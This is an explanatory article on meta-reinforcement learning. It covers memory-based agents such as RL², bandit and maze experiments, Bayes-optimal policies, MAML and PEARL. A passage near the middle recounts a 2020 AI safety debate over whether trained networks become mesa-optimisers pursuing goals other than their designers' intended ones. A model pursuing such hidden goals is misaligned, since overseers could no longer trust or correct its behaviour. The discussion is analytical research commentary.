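# Generalisation and sample cost in meta-reinforcement learning

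## What meta-reinforcement learning is and how it is tested

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can later learn a new one within a few attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces an agent that does well at the task it practised. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which the initial training uses a great deal of data, but the agent then needs little data for each new task. A less obvious drawback, also noted in the survey, is that the agent's way of learning fits the tasks it trained on and may work badly on others.

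*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field, traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on series of related prediction problems. The trained networks could then learn new problems with their weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) held fixed. In 2016, *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, and *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning.

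### Reinforcement learning and hidden information

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a robot in a maze would include the robot's position and the layout of the walls. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset to an end point. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected return.

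This search takes a lot of practice. Duan and colleagues noted that the best agents at the time needed nearly 40 days of uninterrupted play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the gap mainly to the lack of a good prior, which means the agent has to relearn how the world works from scratch for every game.

Often the agent does not see the whole state, and researchers call such problems partially observable. The robot's camera, for example, shows the corridor ahead but no map. Two junctions may look identical but require opposite turns, so a policy that reacts only to the current image will get one of them wrong. The agent needs some memory of how it got there.

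As Beck and colleagues explain, meta-reinforcement learning is a special case of partial observability in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the task. An agent may see its exact position in a maze but not know which of many possible mazes it is in, or where the reward is. It can find out only by acting and remembering the results. If the agent were told which task it faced, the problem would reduce to the easier one of multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent does not need to explore to identify the task.

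### Two loops

Suppose an agent gets three attempts, or episodes, at an unknown maze. The walls and the target stay fixed, and the agent returns to the start after each episode but keeps its memory. The three episodes make up one trial, after which the experimenter clears the agent's memory and picks another maze. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.01 points for every step. The table gives invented but plausible step counts for the same agent at three stages of its training.

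| Stage of training | Steps, attempt 1 | Steps, attempt 2 | Steps, attempt 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Late | 70 | 20 | 20 | 1.9 |

The inner loop, which adapts quickly to one particular maze, produces the improvement along the bottom row, from 70 steps to 20. The weights stay the same in all three attempts and only the contents of the agent's memory change, which is called in-context adaptation. Some other methods let the inner loop change the weights too. The outer loop, which slowly adjusts the weights over many thousands of mazes, produces the improvement from the top row to the bottom row. By the middle stage the agent is competent at mazes in general, but it learns nothing about the particular maze it is in, so its third attempt is no better than its first. By the late stage it spends the first attempt exploring,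 which takes extra steps, and walks straight to the target in the other two.

The phase in which the outer loop runs is meta-training. In meta-testing the agent faces new tasks, and the outer loop no longer runs.

Papers on meta-reinforcement learning use "episode" and "trial" in conflicting ways. Duan and colleagues use "episode" for one attempt at a task and "trial" for the whole series of attempts at that task, and most later work follows them. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) knowingly reversed the two words in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which presents AdA, an agent for a large simulated 3D world. Wang and colleagues also call the whole run on one task an episode, and in their simplest experiments a trial is a single choice between two slot-machine arms. "The agent adapts within three trials" can therefore mean three choices, three attempts at one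 task, or three separate tasks. From here on, "episode" means one attempt and "trial" means the whole series.

### The objective

The outer loop looks for the weights that give the highest expected reward over a whole trial, averaged over tasks. With θ for the weights, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}G_n\right]\right]$$

Here M is a task drawn from the distribution p(M), N is the number of episodes in a trial, and G_n is the return in the nth episode. The inner average is over randomness in the environment and in the agent's choice of actions, and the outer average is over tasks.

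Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, meta-reinforcement learning optimises the cross-episode return, which is the sum of returns over several episodes. In the table, the middle-stage agent earns 0.4 on its first episode and the late agent earns 0.3, so the middle-stage agent is better under a one-episode objective. Over three episodes, the late agent is better. Exploratory steps get credit for the short routes they make possible later, so training can favour exploration without an explicit exploration rule.

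How strongly training favours exploration depends on the weight given to later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a second discount factor that applies between episodes, set by default to 0.6. In the maze, the second attempt would then count for 60% and the third for 36%, and the exploring agent would still score higher, by 1.07 to 0.78. With a factor below about 0.21 it would score lower, and training would favour the agent that never learns the map.

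In a second common form of the objective, only rewards earned after the first few episodes count. Beck and colleagues point out that the two forms lead to different exploration strategies, since an agent can take risks in the uncounted episodes without lowering its score. In the maze, an agent with one uncounted attempt should use all of it to map the corridors. Leaving early episodes uncounted would be a poor assumption for the survey's running example, a robot cook that must learn its way around a customer's kitchen, because every early action may break something.

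The distribution p(M) matters as much as the reward because it acts as the agent's prior, its starting belief about what tasks are like. If the target were always in the northern half of the training mazes, the best agent under this objective would search the north first and might never learn to search the south. The objective doesn't penalise this, so only a test on mazes with the target in the south would reveal it.

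### Three tests of generalisation

The least demanding test uses a new task from the same family as the training tasks, such as a maze whose map the agent has not seen but which was generated in the same way as the training maps. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses "generalisation" only for tests on tasks from the training distribution and "out-of-distribution performance" for tests on other tasks, but many papers use the terms more loosely.

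New task families are a harder test than new variations of familiar ones. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. Their agent succeeded more than half the time on task families kept out of training. Even these families share the format of their observations and actions with the training families, so the results don't show whether the agent can generalise to tasks with a different format.

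A test can also differ from training in its rules, such as the number of attempts allowed per trial. The Adaptive Agents Team trained AdA on trials of one to six attempts, then tested it on trials of up to thirteen. This can be difficult even if the tasks are no less familiar, because by the seventh attempt the agent has a longer history to use than it had in training. Duan and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test, training on two attempts per maze and testing on up to five.

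Experiments do not always fall neatly under one of these. A maze larger than any in training keeps the structure of the family but lies outside the range the agent practised on, so whether it counts as a new family depends partly on how one describes the family. The parts of a task can also vary separately. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as an environment paired with an objective, and hold out each on its own. An agent may then face a known layout with an unseen goal, an unseen layout with a known goal, or an unseen layout with an unseen goal. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers held out to interpret a report of success on "held-out tasks".

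### First attempts and later attempts

An agent's score on a new task can reflect both its zero-shot ability and its ability to adapt. The Adaptive Agents Team separate the two by varying the number of attempts. The zero-shot score is the agent's score when it gets a single attempt at a held-out task. Adaptation is the improvement in its last-attempt score as the number of attempts grows. The middle-stage agent in the maze table has a decent zero-shot score but does not adapt. An evaluation that reported only first attempts would rank it above the late-stage agent.

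An agent can also learn during its first attempt, which blurs this separation. Najar and colleagues tested this on a pushing task with a hidden goal by switching off the part of their agent's memory that updates within an episode. With the updates on, the agent succeeded much more often in the first episode, when it had no earlier attempt to draw on. Without them, it started low and improved, but was still behind after 25 episodes. The agent without updates therefore gained more over later attempts partly because it learned less during the first, so gains should be interpreted alongside the starting level.

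Some scores rise with the number of attempts even when the agent learns nothing between them, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. Jiang and colleagues end a trial at the first success and report the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their base language model, with plain prompting and no further training, solved 6.8% of tasks within one attempt and 12.9% within three. Showing adaptation therefore requires a comparison with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but carries nothing over between them.

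The term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" can be confusing because it refers to a different line of research, in which an agent receives a large set of reward-labelled examples of the new objective before it acts. Grigsby and colleagues warn that this approach does not suit zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where the agent has to do well on its first attempt with no earlier data on the task.

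### Three quantities called sample efficiency

"Sample efficiency" has at least three meanings in this field: the number of environment steps an agent needs to adapt to a new task, the number of steps used in meta-training, and the number of distinct training tasks. AdA's main single-agent experiment has a figure for each. An attempt lasts 75 to 300 steps, so even thirteen attempts at a new task take at most 3,900. Meta-training took 100 billion steps, about 26 million times as many. The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, formed by combining 50,000 simulated worlds with 500,000 games.

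At 75 steps or more per attempt, 100 billion steps allow at most 1.3 billion attempts, so the agent can have trained on at most about 5% of the tasks in that pool. Papers more often report how many tasks researchers can generate than how many an agent has practised, which makes the size of the pool easy to misread.

Surveys use "sample efficiency" in different senses. Hoppmann and Scholz apply it to the experience an agent collects on the new task, and distinguish it from adaptation speed, which counts rounds of learning however much data each one uses. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to training, and deliberately defines it broadly to cover the amount of data, the amount of expert demonstration and the number of different tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz also complain that papers tend to leave such measures implicit in their graphs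 and tables, which makes it impossible to compare results across papers.

The remedy is to hold one count of steps fixed while comparing another. Najar and colleagues compare adaptation after equal training in a maze task where the only reward is at the goal. After 1.5 million training steps for every method, their agent took an average of 195 steps to reach the goal or run out of time, compared with 373 and 427 for two rival agents. Without such a control, an agent that adapts in 200 steps after ten billion steps of training and one that adapts in 2,000 after ten million could each be called the more sample-efficient. Which one needs fewer steps overall depends on how many new tasks it will face.

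## How training turns an agent's memory into a learner

The late-stage agent in the maze table learned each new maze by changing only its memory. The two 2016 papers that brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning use nearly the same design. A recurrent network picks the actions and receives its past rewards as an input, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on many tasks. Neither team programmed in a rule for exploring or for updating estimates. The weights stay fixed after training, unlike in methods that adapt by gradient steps.

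### What the network receives and keeps

At each step, the RL² network of Duan and colleagues receives the current observation, the last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It uses these and its hidden state, a list of numbers that holds information from earlier steps, to compute a new hidden state and a probability for each action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm receives the reward. Here the policy also needs it, to tell one task from another. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on even their easiest task. The network also needs its last action as an input, because it outputs only probabilities and a random draw then picks the action. The flag lets the network distinguish a reset to the starting point from a result of its own last move.

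The agent carries its hidden state from one episode to the next within a trial. Without it, the second attempt at a maze could be no better than the first. The state is reset between trials because the agent would otherwise start a new maze with information about the previous one. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that clear part of the hidden state after every episode, and found no improvement.

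Duan and colleagues point out that maximising total reward per trial is equivalent to minimising regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the task from the start. Hoppmann and Scholz note that the inner and outer stages are separable only in theory, since a single network serves both.

### Tests on bandits

A multi-armed bandit is an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has a fixed number of pulls, so testing other arms leaves fewer pulls for the one that looks best so far. Decades of research on this problem have produced strong algorithms to compare with the learned strategies. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from the player's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. The Gittins index scores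 each arm by its expected payout plus the value of learning more about it, and pulling the highest-scoring arm is optimal when the arms are independent and the game goes on indefinitely with discounted rewards.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network of 48 memory units on two-armed bandits, drawing each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1. Training took two million pulls, split into 20,000 trials of 100. They then froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new bandits. It had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. This result is the average of the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than what a typical run produces. Wang and colleagues chose the five on one half of the test bandits and scored them on the other half, which guards against picking lucky runs.

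Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls and tuned the hand-designed algorithms separately for each setting. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits in three of their nine settings.

| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
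| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform the Gittins index in short games because the index assumes a game without a fixed end, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. In the longest game with the most arms, RL² did clearly worse. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then matched that strategy on new bandits. The outer loop had therefore failed to find a better strategy that the network could represent.

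The same pattern appeared in a harder set of tasks, in which actions also moved the agent among ten states. With 10 episodes per task, RL² earned 156.2 and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,914 and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 1,974. Training took a lot of data even for problems this small. The bandit networks trained for up to 1,000 rounds with a batch size of 250,000, and the ten-state networks for up to 10,000 rounds. The paper does not state the unit of batch size, but if it is environment steps, the limits were 250 million and 2.5 billion steps.

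So far the learned strategies had matched existing algorithms. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with structure that general-purpose algorithms ignore. In one set of bandits, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. When tested on these linked arms, networks trained on them did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. But they did worse than the independently trained networks when both were tested on independent arms.

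Transfer among the linked bandits was uneven too. Networks trained on payouts of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 0.75 and 0.25, did as well on the hard case of 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on that case. Networks trained only on the hard case did relatively poorly on the others.

Another of their bandits favoured giving up some immediate reward to gain information. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pull among the others. The agent can then pull the best arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the first ten arms one by one until the best is found, then staying with it, yields 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went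 straight to the best arm. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use the information from the eleventh arm, because they treat each arm's reward as information about that arm only.

The networks could also adjust how fast they learned. In bandits whose payouts changed slowly during some trials and quickly during others, the networks relied more on recent rewards when payouts were changing quickly. Their weights were frozen, and they weren't told which kind of trial they were in.

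### Mazes and the two-step task

Duan and colleagues also trained RL² to find a target in a maze from camera images. Each trial was two episodes of up to 250 steps in the same 5×5 maze, and training used 1,000 combinations of map and target position. On 1,000 new combinations, the average successful route fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. When they allowed five episodes, the average rose slightly, to between 43 and 44 steps in the last three, so the agent kept most of its gain beyond the two episodes it had trained on but did not improve further. In larger 9×9 mazes, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 71% of these mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones.

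These figures come from the best training run, and Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly with the random initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. Wang and colleagues found similar variation between runs on a task with pairs of unfamiliar pictures, where one picture in each pair was always rewarded. Successful networks chose at random once and then picked the rewarded picture every time, even with pictures not seen in training. With the better of two network designs, only 43% of runs reached that level.

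The two-step task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to tell habit from planning. The agent first chooses between two actions. The first leads to room A 75% of the time and otherwise to room B, and the second has the reverse odds. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which room is better changes from trial to trial. Suppose the agent picks the first action, ends up in room B, the less likely room, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded will pick the first action again, whereas one that takes the layout into account will switch to the second action, which usually leads to room B.

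The trained network switched, which neuroscientists conventionally take as a sign of planning with an internal model of the task. Yet the algorithm that trained it was model-free, meaning that it adjusts action choices from rewards without building such a model. Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system can make the same choices if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network worked like this. The network would only need to track which room seems to give rewards and have a fixed response for each case. They do not report how long they trained the network on this task.

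### Why the best policy is Bayesian

In the experiments, networks approach the performance of algorithms built on probability theory, although they are never given the probabilities of tasks during training. To see why, suppose every training task is a bandit with two arms, A and B. In half of the tasks, A gives a reward with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. In the other half, these probabilities are swapped.

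Suppose the agent pulls A first in 1,000 training trials. A is the good arm in 500 of them and pays in about 450 of those. It is the bad arm in the other 500 and pays in about 50. The agent therefore gets a reward from A in about 500 trials, and A is the good arm in 90% of them. The network has received identical inputs in all these rewarded trials, so it must respond to them in the same way. Pulling A again earns the most on average. It pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for the first pull.

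Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, also gives 90%. The outer loop never computed it. It only had to find the response with the highest average reward, and the mix of tasks behind each history already had the right proportions. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed that this holds in general. If h is the history of a trial so far, the best policy picks the action a with the highest value of

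$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\;\middle|\;M,h,a\right]$$

Here P(M | h) is the probability of task M given the history, r is the next reward, and h′ is the history one step later. The sum weights each possible task by its probability. The future term includes the reward the agent can earn later by using the information it gains now, so the policy may give up immediate reward to explore. There is no future term after the last step of the trial. A policy that makes this trade-off perfectly is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

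Computing the formula directly is impractical for all but the simplest problems. Ortega and colleagues describe meta-training as doing the work in advance, so that the finished network only has to update its memory and look up a response. The memory only has to hold a summary of the history that is sufficient for choosing well. For predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, because the order of the tosses makes no difference. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the chance of heads after H heads and T tails is (H + 1)/(H + T + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory units on this task and plotted its internal states, which formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

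The theorem is about the best policy, which training may not find. The network must be able to represent that policy and have enough memory, and training must reach the optimum. On the 50-armed bandit, the imitation experiment showed that the network met the first two conditions, but training did not reach the optimum. Ortega and colleagues add that for histories that never came up in training, including histories longer than any training trial, the response depends on how the network happens to generalise.

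### A bandit on which the learned rule fails

In the two-armed example, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only one number, a tally of the evidence about which arm is good. The tally goes up by 1 after a reward from A or a failure on B, since either is nine times as likely if A is the good arm, and down by 1 after a failure on A or a reward from B. The agent pulls A when the tally is positive, B when it is negative, and either when it is zero. With a tally of 1 the probability that A is the good arm is 90%, and with a tally of 2 it is 98.8%. On the training tasks, the expected reward rises from 0.5 on the first pull to 0.82 on the second and 0.88 on the fourth, and approaches the maximum of 0.9.

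The same agent now plays a bandit in which arm A gives a reward with probability 0.3 and arm B with probability 0.2. An agent that always pulled A, the better arm, would average 0.30 per pull. But under this agent's rule, each failure on one arm counts as evidence for the other. A fails 70% of the time and B fails 80% of the time, so the agent keeps switching between them.

The average change in the tally determines how often the agent pulls each arm. A pull of A moves the tally by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a pull of B moves it by 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Over a long run these changes must cancel out, so if p is the share of pulls that go to A, then 0.4p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The agent earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26 per pull. Choosing at random would earn 0.25 and always pulling A would earn 0.3, so the rule achieves only a fifth of the possible gain over random play.

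Even after 10,000 pulls, the agent still pulls A about 60% of the time, because its single tally cannot represent both arms being poor. The agent's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. In the long run, the tally is at least 2 or at most −2 about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to at least 98.8% certainty about which arm is the good one. That figure is calculated on the assumption that the bandit is one of the two training tasks, so the new bandit has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

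An agent trained on a wider range of bandits would do better here. If it kept separate counts for each arm, it would learn that both arms have low payout rates and would slowly settle on A. But it would do worse on the original tasks. With independent arms and every payout rate equally likely, one reward from A raises A's expected payout only to 0.67, and a failure on A gives no information about B. Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in their trained networks, where training on linked arms helped on linked arms and hurt on independent ones. Unlike the agent in the invented example, a real network may not follow the Bayesian rule at all on histories that were very rare in training, such as a dozen failures in a row.

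### Comparing trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues checked the theory on 14 small tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Trials lasted 20 steps, and training took 10 million steps for the prediction tasks and 100 million for the bandits. They trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights.

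The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. On the bandits with uniformly drawn payouts, training reduced the gap in reward between network and optimal agent to about a twentieth of its initial size. The ten networks differed from one another early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

Similar behaviour could come from different internal workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' states. They borrowed a test from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be matched to a state of the first that changes in the same way and gives the same outputs. They fed the network and the optimal agent identical histories, trained a second network to translate the states of one into states of the other, and measured the errors in the translated states and the resulting outputs.

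The optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well. The trained networks often simulated the optimal agent less well, probably because they keep more information than they need. The optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. A trained network may be in two different states that lead to the same prediction, and nothing in its training penalises this redundancy. The researchers also point out that even untrained networks scored well on the state comparison in the bandit tasks, since a large random network tends to give every history its own state. The evidence for Bayesian computation therefore depends on both the states and the outputs matching.

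*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, by Alver and Precup (2021), tests the same idea in another way. They trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after each episode, so it could not learn from one episode to the next, but they gave it the identity of the task as an input from the second episode on. It performed the same as a normal RL² agent, scoring 9.5 out of 10 on a simple bandit and taking an average of 15.5 steps to reach the goal in a corridor. Alver and Precup conclude that the normal agent carries a belief about which task it is in from one episode to the next. However, each of their environments had only two tasks, so the task's identity was the only useful thing to remember. They use this idea to explain why, in other researchers' work, an RL² agent trained to walk a simulated ant robot forwards could not make it walk backwards. If walking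 backwards was never among the training tasks, the agent's memory has no way to represent the belief that it is the current task.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to more problems, including bandits whose payouts change and a task in which the agent can give up some reward to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Standard agents often reached optimal policies without learning the compact optimal summary. The researchers then built agents with a separate memory module, trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and a policy that acts on the module's output. These agents' internal states were closer to the optimal beliefs, and they generalised better. On difficult tasks that required actively seeking information, only the agents with the predictive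 module learned the optimal policy. A standard network can therefore match the optimal agent's reward in training while representing the task in a way that generalises less well.

### Does learning in memory imply search?

In 2018 Wang and several of the same colleagues proposed that the brain works in a similar way. In their account, the dopamine system, which signals the difference between expected and actual reward, acts as the outer loop. It slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, which then learns quickly through changes in its activity. Networks with frozen weights reproduced several experimental findings in monkeys and people. Neuroscientists are still pursuing the idea. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) attributes meta-reinforcement learning to one part of the prefrontal cortex,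 and *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) links meta-learning to changes in the region's activity.

The 2018 work led to a dispute among AI safety researchers in 2020, which began with an online post about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of the neuroscientists behind the work. Botvinick had described how the team trained a network with one learning algorithm and were surprised to find that a second had appeared inside it. By his account, this will happen whenever reinforcement learning is used to train the weights of a system with memory on related tasks. The post presented this as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process, possibly towards a goal other than the one its designers trained it for.

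Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result follows from elementary theory. In a bandit with unknown payouts, any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so a trained network will adapt to its rewards, and seeing this happen should not change anyone's views much. Shah did not object to calling this adaptation a learning algorithm, but he said that many people take mesa-optimisation to mean an internal search, in which the network evaluates different options. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is searching, because one that had memorised good responses would act the same way.

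The post's author replied that the original researchers had experience in machine learning and were still surprised. Shah accepted this as some evidence against his claim that specialists would find the result obvious. The author also argued that the two-step experiment was evidence of planning, and that it was hard to see how a network could solve new mazes without something reasonably called search. Another participant argued that these networks do more than follow a simple rule such as staying with the last arm that gave a reward, since theory and experiment suggest that they track the statistics a Bayesian would need. Others worried about the definition. Shah replied that if "search" covers every kind of adaptation, then any generally capable agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and the experiments add no evidence.

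The evidence on search favours Shah. The optimal rule for the linked bandit is to keep a tally and compare it with zero, which involves no search and produces exactly the kind of fast learning that the post described. The two-step result is weak evidence for planning, because Wang and colleagues themselves suspected a simpler explanation. Mikulik and colleagues did look inside their networks, and found a running summary of past observations.

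Shah's argument that the results were to be expected is less secure, because it assumes that training gets close to the best policy. More than half of the runs on the picture task did not reach the top level, and RL² missed a strategy for 50-armed bandits that its network could have represented. Theory predicts what the outer loop would produce if it fully succeeded, but experiments were needed to find out how often it does.

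A later essay argued that reinforcement learning normally produces this kind of learning, because most training set-ups that researchers care about include the necessary ingredients, such as a memory and some variety in the tasks. Even a single game with varying starting positions can count as a distribution of tasks. Ortega and colleagues had made a related point about prediction. If a learner with a limited number of memory states processes one endless stream of data, some memory state must keep recurring. The stretches between its occurrences then act as separate training tasks, even though nobody divided up the data. Ortega and colleagues warn that designers can't easily control what a system learns in this way.

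The essay also suggested that a large network could approximate the Bayesian average by picking a few likely tasks, working out the best action for each, and weighing the results, which would look a lot like planning. The network could instead learn shortcuts that produce the same answer in one pass, and the essay left open which method training would favour. Either way, a network that can learn with frozen weights may acquire new abilities after training ends, which matters for safety.

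## Adapting by gradient steps, task inference and learned update rules

RL² learns its entire inner loop from the training tasks, so nothing guarantees that it will behave sensibly on an unfamiliar one. Other methods fix part of the inner loop by hand. Their outer loop learns only the rest, which may be the network's starting weights, a way to identify the task, or the formula that turns experience into weight changes.

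### Learning the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which adapts to a new task by ordinary gradient descent. The outer loop learns the weights from which the descent starts. Let L_i(θ) be the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is the expected return with its sign reversed. The inner loop takes a step of size α on that task:

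$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights with its own step size β:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The outer loop updates the starting weights θ to reduce the loss at the adapted weights θ′. It therefore favours starting weights that perform well after the inner step, however badly they perform before it. In each round of meta-training, the agent plays episodes of several tasks with the shared starting weights and computes a separate adapted copy of the weights for each task. The agent then plays new episodes with each copy, and the outer update uses the data from these episodes.

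An invented example shows the difference this makes. A robot earns 1 point for running in the right direction, which is forwards in half of the tasks and backwards in the other half. Its policy has a single weight x, and it runs forwards with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Every value of x earns 0.5 on average, so ordinary training on both tasks does not favour any value. MAML favours p = 0.5, because the gradient has size p(1 − p) and is largest there. With a step size of 8, a robot that starts at p = 0.5 runs in the right direction 88% of the time after one step on either task. A robot that starts at p = 0.95 runs backwards only 7% of the time after one step on the backward task, and averages 0.52 over the two tasks.

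Finn and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained two simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", to run at a given speed or in a given direction. MAML agents adapted substantially after one gradient step. Agents pretrained conventionally on the same tasks adapted much more slowly, and in some cases did worse than agents that started from random weights.

The outer update requires second derivatives because it differentiates through the inner gradient step. Leaving them out makes little difference to accuracy, at least for image classification. On one test with a single example per class, it lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 48.1% and made the network computations about a third faster.

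### Why gradient steps can keep improving

MAML produces only a starting point, so the agent can keep taking gradient steps as long as it has data. Finn and colleagues trained their agents to do well after a single step, but the agents continued to improve with more steps.

Gradient steps can also be expected to improve performance on tasks unlike any in training, because the rewards on the new task determine the direction of each step through a formula that is the same for every task. A small enough step along an accurate gradient raises the expected return unless the gradient is zero. In a memory-based agent, by contrast, the trained weights determine how each reward changes the memory, and the outer loop has trained those weights only on the training tasks.

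On the earlier bandit, where arm A pays out with probability 0.3 and arm B with probability 0.2, the tally rule earned 0.26 per pull however long it played. Suppose a gradient learner plays the same bandit, pulling A with probability p and using the same one-weight policy as the robot. Its expected reward per pull is 0.2 + 0.1p, and the gradient with respect to the weight is 0.1p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Each accurate gradient step therefore makes A more likely, and the expected reward approaches the maximum of 0.3.

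Gradient ascent can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be much better. It is also very slow if the starting policy almost never tries the right action, and an agent that finds no reward has no gradient to follow. Finn and colleagues tested MAML on new goals, speeds and directions within the training families, so their results don't show how well it adapts to unfamiliar families. Researchers can also fine-tune the weights of an RL² network on a new task, although RL² training, unlike MAML, doesn't select starting weights for this purpose.

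### The price of a gradient step

An agent must estimate the gradient from experience, and its estimates are noisy. On the same bandit, a reward from A pushes the weight up by 1 − p and a reward from B pushes it down by p. At p = 0.5, the average push per pull is 0.025, but its standard deviation is 0.25, ten times as large. Even the average over 100 pulls has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The tally agent, by contrast, can be almost certain of the better arm after two pulls on the bandits it trained for.

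The running robots needed 20 episodes of 200 steps, or 4,000 environment steps, for most gradient steps. The ant needed 40 episodes, or 8,000 steps, when the task was to choose between forwards and backwards. Each further gradient step requires a new batch of episodes, because the gradient estimate is valid only for data from the current policy. During these episodes the agent explores only through the randomness of its policy, and it cannot use what it finds until the batch is complete.

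### PEARL: guessing the task and reusing old data

Adaptation can need far less data if the agent only has to work out which task it faces. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, built an agent called PEARL around a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that describes the task. The weights stay fixed on a new task. An encoder network turns each step of experience c_n (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) into a bell curve over possible values of z, and multiplies the curves together:

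$$q(z\mid c_1,\dots,c_N)\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Psi(z\mid c_n)$$

The order of the steps doesn't affect the product, which suits a task whose rules stay the same. Each extra curve narrows the product, so the agent becomes more certain as it collects experience.

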